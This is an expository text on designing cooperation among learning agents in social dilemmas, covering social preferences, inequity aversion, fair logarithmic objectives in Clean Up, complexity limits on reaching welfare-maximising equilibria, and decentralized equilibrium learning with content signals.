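Summing rewards gives every agent's reward equal weight. A designer can instead give agents a social preference, which adds to each agent's own reward a term for how the others are doing. Two common kinds have quite different effects in the prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects).

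The first is a weight w on the other agent's reward. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if w is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so it cooperates if w is above 1/4. If w is above 2/3, cooperation is therefore best whatever the other agent does.

The second is inequity aversion, which subtracts β from the agent's reward for each unit it is ahead and α for each unit it is behind. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 − 5β, so the agent prefers to cooperate if β is above 0.4. But cooperating with a defector is worth −5α, while mutual defection is still worth 1. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium however large the penalties are, and learners that start out defecting have no incentive to switch.

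In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) report that inequity aversion failed to produce cooperation in two versions of the prisoner's dilemma that differed only in the scale of the payoffs. Agents that learn how much to reward one another cooperated at the original scale but not after rescaling. A weight on the other agent's reward avoids this problem, because multiplying all payoffs by the same number leaves the thresholds of 2/3 and 1/4 unchanged.

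Altmann and colleagues propose peer payments that adapt to the scale of the rewards. An agent that has just done at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported reward. The sender adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has given from its own. If a defector gets 5 and the cooperator it exploits has been averaging 0, the reply is −5. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5, so cooperation is now the better choice whether the other agent cooperates or defects. They prove that these incentives remain when the payoffs are shifted or rescaled, but not that learning will converge to cooperation.

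### A fair objective that raises the total

Agents can also care about the others through a welfare function other than the sum. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) give each agent the objective

log Vᵢ + w Σⱼ≠ᵢ log Vⱼ

where Vᵢ is agent i's expected return. At w = 1, all agents maximise the sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the Nash product.

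In a social dilemma, a smaller weight can be enough to sustain cooperation under this objective than under a plain sum. Logarithms need positive payoffs, so add 1 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. Xu and colleagues' formula then gives a threshold of

w = (log 6 − log 4) / (log 4 − log 1) ≈ 0.29

compared with 2/3 before. Defecting raises the agent's own payoff by half but cuts the other's to a quarter, and logarithms compare proportions. As always with the Nash product, the answer depends on where zero is. Adding 10 instead of 1 raises the threshold to about 0.55. The threshold also ensures only that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. At w = 0.3, with 1 added to each payoff, mutual defection is one too.

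Xu and colleagues tested the objective in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if some agents clean a river. Seven agents played episodes of 100 steps. By the end of training, they ate about 40 apples per episode when all of them maximised the sum of their returns, and about 120 when all of them maximised the fair objective with w = 1. They also divided the apples much more evenly under the fair objective. When they maximised the sum, only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini index, which is 0 for perfect equality, was near 0.8.

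Changing the objective cannot raise the highest achievable total, so the agents trained on the sum must have failed to maximize it. Xu and colleagues attribute this failure to the shared reward, which benefits each agent regardless of what it does. The fair objective divides each agent's advantage by its expected return, which reduces the influence of agents that are already doing well and gives the others a stronger incentive to try something new.

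Even for the fair objective, giving the group partial weight worked better than giving it full weight. Among the weights that Xu and colleagues tried with their PPO-based method, 0.7 gave the most apples. A weight of 1 gave the fewest apples and the most unequal division, and 0.2 also lowered the harvest. This fits the idea that an agent learns faster when its own results are easier to distinguish from the group's, as long as it gives the group enough weight to keep cleaning. A designer may therefore get more welfare by training agents on an objective other than the welfare function used to evaluate them.

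The evidence comes from short training runs of 300,000 steps. Xu and colleagues note that newer learning algorithms might improve the results for the sum, and that seven agents put little pressure on the supply of apples, so scarcity could change the comparison.

### Eaters and cleaners

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, from October 2026, compares several social preferences in a longer version of Clean Up, with five agents and 1,000 steps per episode. Some agents observed the other agents' actual rewards, while others had to estimate them, as people do. To make these estimates, each agent learned a model of its own reward from experience, then applied it to what it saw the others doing. An agent that has been rewarded for eating an apple therefore estimates that others are rewarded for eating apples too.

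The results are averages over eight runs:

| | Total apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No social preference** | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| **Weight on others' actual rewards** | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| **Fixed mix of own and others' actual rewards** | 1,405 | 65 | 5 |
| **Inequity aversion, actual rewards** | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| **Inequity aversion, estimated rewards** | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

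Nash welfare here is a geometric mean of the agents' returns, with 1 added to each return before averaging and then subtracted from the result. (The constant of 5 given earlier is for Escape Room, another game in the study.) If all agents earn the same, Nash welfare equals their average return. It is 270 in the last row because the five agents shared the 1,353 apples almost equally.

The researchers chose the settings for each learner on three trial runs, once by total return and once by Nash welfare. Across all the social preferences, the learner chosen by total return is in the third row, and the one chosen by Nash welfare is in the last. They are different kinds of learner, not one learner tuned in two ways. The 95% intervals for their totals, 1,405 ± 316 and 1,353 ± 93, overlap widely, so there is no clear evidence that the fairer learner collected fewer apples. The difference in how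 they divided the apples is much larger than the variation between runs.

Three trial runs are also too few to choose a setting reliably. Among agents with a fixed mix of rewards, those using the setting chosen by Nash welfare later collected 1,710 apples, more than those using the setting chosen by total return, but their Nash welfare was only 61 and the poorest agent got nothing.

The unequal groups split into eaters and cleaners. When agents put weight on others' actual rewards, the richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. This preference doesn't discourage such a split, because cleaners are also rewarded when others eat apples. Under inequity aversion with estimated rewards, the two poorest agents did 51% of the cleaning, close to the 40% they would do if the work were shared equally.

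Agents with estimated rewards did better than agents that knew the real ones, probably because they also looked ahead. Inequity aversion compares what agents have earned recently, so an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has been cleaning, even though apples are about to grow near the cleaner. With a strong penalty for being ahead and no look-ahead, the agents stopped eating altogether. The successful learners added an estimate of what each agent could expect to earn from its current position, which roughly doubled their harvest.

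The look-ahead failed when agents could see only the 15 × 15 squares around them. Inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead and no memory collected no apples, whether they used estimated or actual rewards. Without the look-ahead, they collected 111 with estimated rewards and 573 with actual ones. The reward estimates were still accurate, but agents misjudged the prospects of others who saw a different part of the map.

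### When agents value things differently

Agents that judge others by their own reward are comparing utilities on the assumption that everyone is alike. To test this assumption, the researchers made apples worth 2 to two of the five agents in Clean Up and 1 to the others. A group maximizing total utility would have left more of the cleaning to the agents who valued apples less, but no group clearly did so. The agents who valued apples more ate about as many as the rest and earned about twice the return, even when the agents could observe one another's actual rewards. The mistaken estimates did no visible harm, but only because the agents that could observe actual rewards did not make use of them.

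Agents can also reach high Nash welfare without a social preference. In Commons Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back if agents eat too many, the learner with the highest Nash welfare was trained only on its own reward, which the researchers had rescaled.

In the game Escape Room, sharing a burden can lower the agents' total return. Agents waiting at a door receive 10 each if at least three of the five agents pull a lever at the same moment, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The best total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. In groups that reached this total, the same three agents pulled the lever every time. The researchers then let each agent track everyone's past returns and discount its own gains if it had been ahead. In one group, this raised the worst-off agent's average return from −1 to 1.3 but lowered the total to 13.1.

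The total fell because the agents did not coordinate their turns. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three of the five did so was 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18, which matches the observed frequency. Giving the agents better information about past returns did not help, because they needed a way to agree on whose turn it was.

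### How fast learners can reach the best equilibrium

Even agents that learn well may need many rounds to reach an outcome that is both stable and near the highest welfare. Average play between two no-regret learners approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) studies how many rounds two such players, with n actions each, need to get close to the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare.

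The players choose their mixed strategies separately in each round, so average play after T rounds is a mixture of T joint policies in which the players randomise independently. Any distribution over joint actions can be written as a weighted mixture of n such policies, each of which fixes a different row and randomises over the columns. In principle, n rounds are therefore enough if some rounds can count for more than others. Linear programming finds the best coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

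Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a near-optimal coarse correlated equilibrium made up of noticeably fewer than n policies, such as n^0.99. Learners with limited computing power therefore need roughly n rounds, even if they know the whole game and coordinate fully. The same is true if welfare is the minimum of the two utilities instead of their sum, or if the learners only have to reach a fixed fraction of the best possible welfare.

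The proof turns a puzzle about acquaintances into a game. Given a list of who knows whom among a number of people, the puzzle is to find a large group in which everybody knows everybody else. In the game, each player either names a person or guesses whom the other player will name:

1. If both players name people, and these two know each other or are the same person, each player gets ½. Naming the same person brings a tiny bonus.
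2. If one player correctly guesses the person the other names, the guesser gets k/2 and the other loses k/2. All other combinations pay nothing.
3. A player who names somebody with a probability well above 1/k gives the other player a reason to guess. In equilibrium, each player must therefore spread its choices over about k people.
4. High welfare requires the players to name people who know each other almost every time. The bonus leads them to choose from the same set of people, so a single joint policy with high welfare reveals a group of about k mutual acquaintances.

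With T policies, the players can divide such a group into T parts and use one part in each policy, so the solution gives a group of only about k/T people. But finding even a very rough approximation to the largest group is NP-hard, so the problem stays hard until T is close to n.

This limit is mild for small tables, since a game with 1,000 actions would need about 1,000 rounds, which is few for a computer. The theorem also requires the players' possible gains from deviating and the loss of welfare to be very small, shrinking as a power of n. For larger errors, Anagnostides and colleagues have weaker results that rest on a further conjecture. In games with compact descriptions, finding the best equilibrium is typically NP-hard even without a limit on the number of rounds.

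The difficulty comes from requiring both stability and welfare. Without the equilibrium condition, one could pick the cell with the highest total from the table. A designer whose agents cannot deviate from their training does not need that condition, but may still have to find the best cell in a table with billions of entries.

### Finding the best equilibrium by trial and signals

Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, give a method for agents that start out knowing nothing about the game and observe only their own payoffs. The agents can exchange short messages over unreliable connections. Learning proceeds in phases:

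1. Each agent picks an action at random and plays it for most of the phase, occasionally trying its other actions.
2. If another action would have paid noticeably more, the agent signals that it is discontent.
3. Otherwise, it signals that it is content with probability ξ^(Cᵢ − uᵢ), where uᵢ is its payoff, Cᵢ is at least its highest possible payoff and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. The lower its payoff, the less likely it is to be content.
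4. Each agent counts how often everyone was content when it was playing each of its actions. After the last phase, it permanently adopts the action with the highest count.

The method favours welfare because the agents' probabilities of signalling content multiply. If no agent wants to deviate, all of them signal content with probability ξ^(C − W), where W is the sum of their payoffs and C is the sum of the Cᵢ. An equilibrium with higher welfare therefore gets unanimous approval more often. With ξ = 0.8 and each Cᵢ = −10, the two commuters with a weight of 0.7 on cost always approve a shared taxi, which is worth −10 to each. They both approve the train, worth −12.5 to each, with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Random choices lead to these two equilibria equally often, so both commuters count about three times as many approvals for the taxi as for the train, and they adopt the taxi.

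If the agents use the logarithms of their payoffs, the method selects the equilibrium with the highest Nash product instead. If they skip the second step, it searches for the highest welfare among all joint actions, including unstable ones. When not all agents in a network can communicate directly, they pass on tables of recent signals, so a message lost in one phase can still arrive in a later one.

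Kiremitci and Sayin prove that, apart from a constant loss per round caused by the occasional trials, the welfare lost through learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their proof assumes a single best equilibrium and phases long enough for the agents to estimate their payoffs exactly. It applies only to pure equilibria, including approximate ones, so it does not conflict with the result of Anagnostides and colleagues about coarse correlated equilibria.

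The method finds good joint actions by chance, which takes a long time in large groups. Kiremitci and Sayin tested it on one randomly generated game with seven agents and three actions each, which has 2,187 joint actions and three pure equilibria. Over 50 runs, the agents' average welfare approached that of the best equilibrium, but the experiment used 250 million rounds, divided into a million phases of 250. Finding the joint action with the highest welfare took no more than a million rounds, because the agents did not have to check whether anyone would deviate. The number of phases required by the proof grows with the square of the number of joint actions, which triples with each additional agent that has three actions.

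The agents must also signal honestly. In the battle of the sexes, the person who prefers the opera could claim to be discontent whenever both go to the football. Only the opera would then get unanimous approval, and both would adopt it. A designer who writes the code for every agent can prevent this. If the agents belong to different people, however, each owner has a reason to change the signals, and the designer again needs payments or some other way to make honesty worthwhile.
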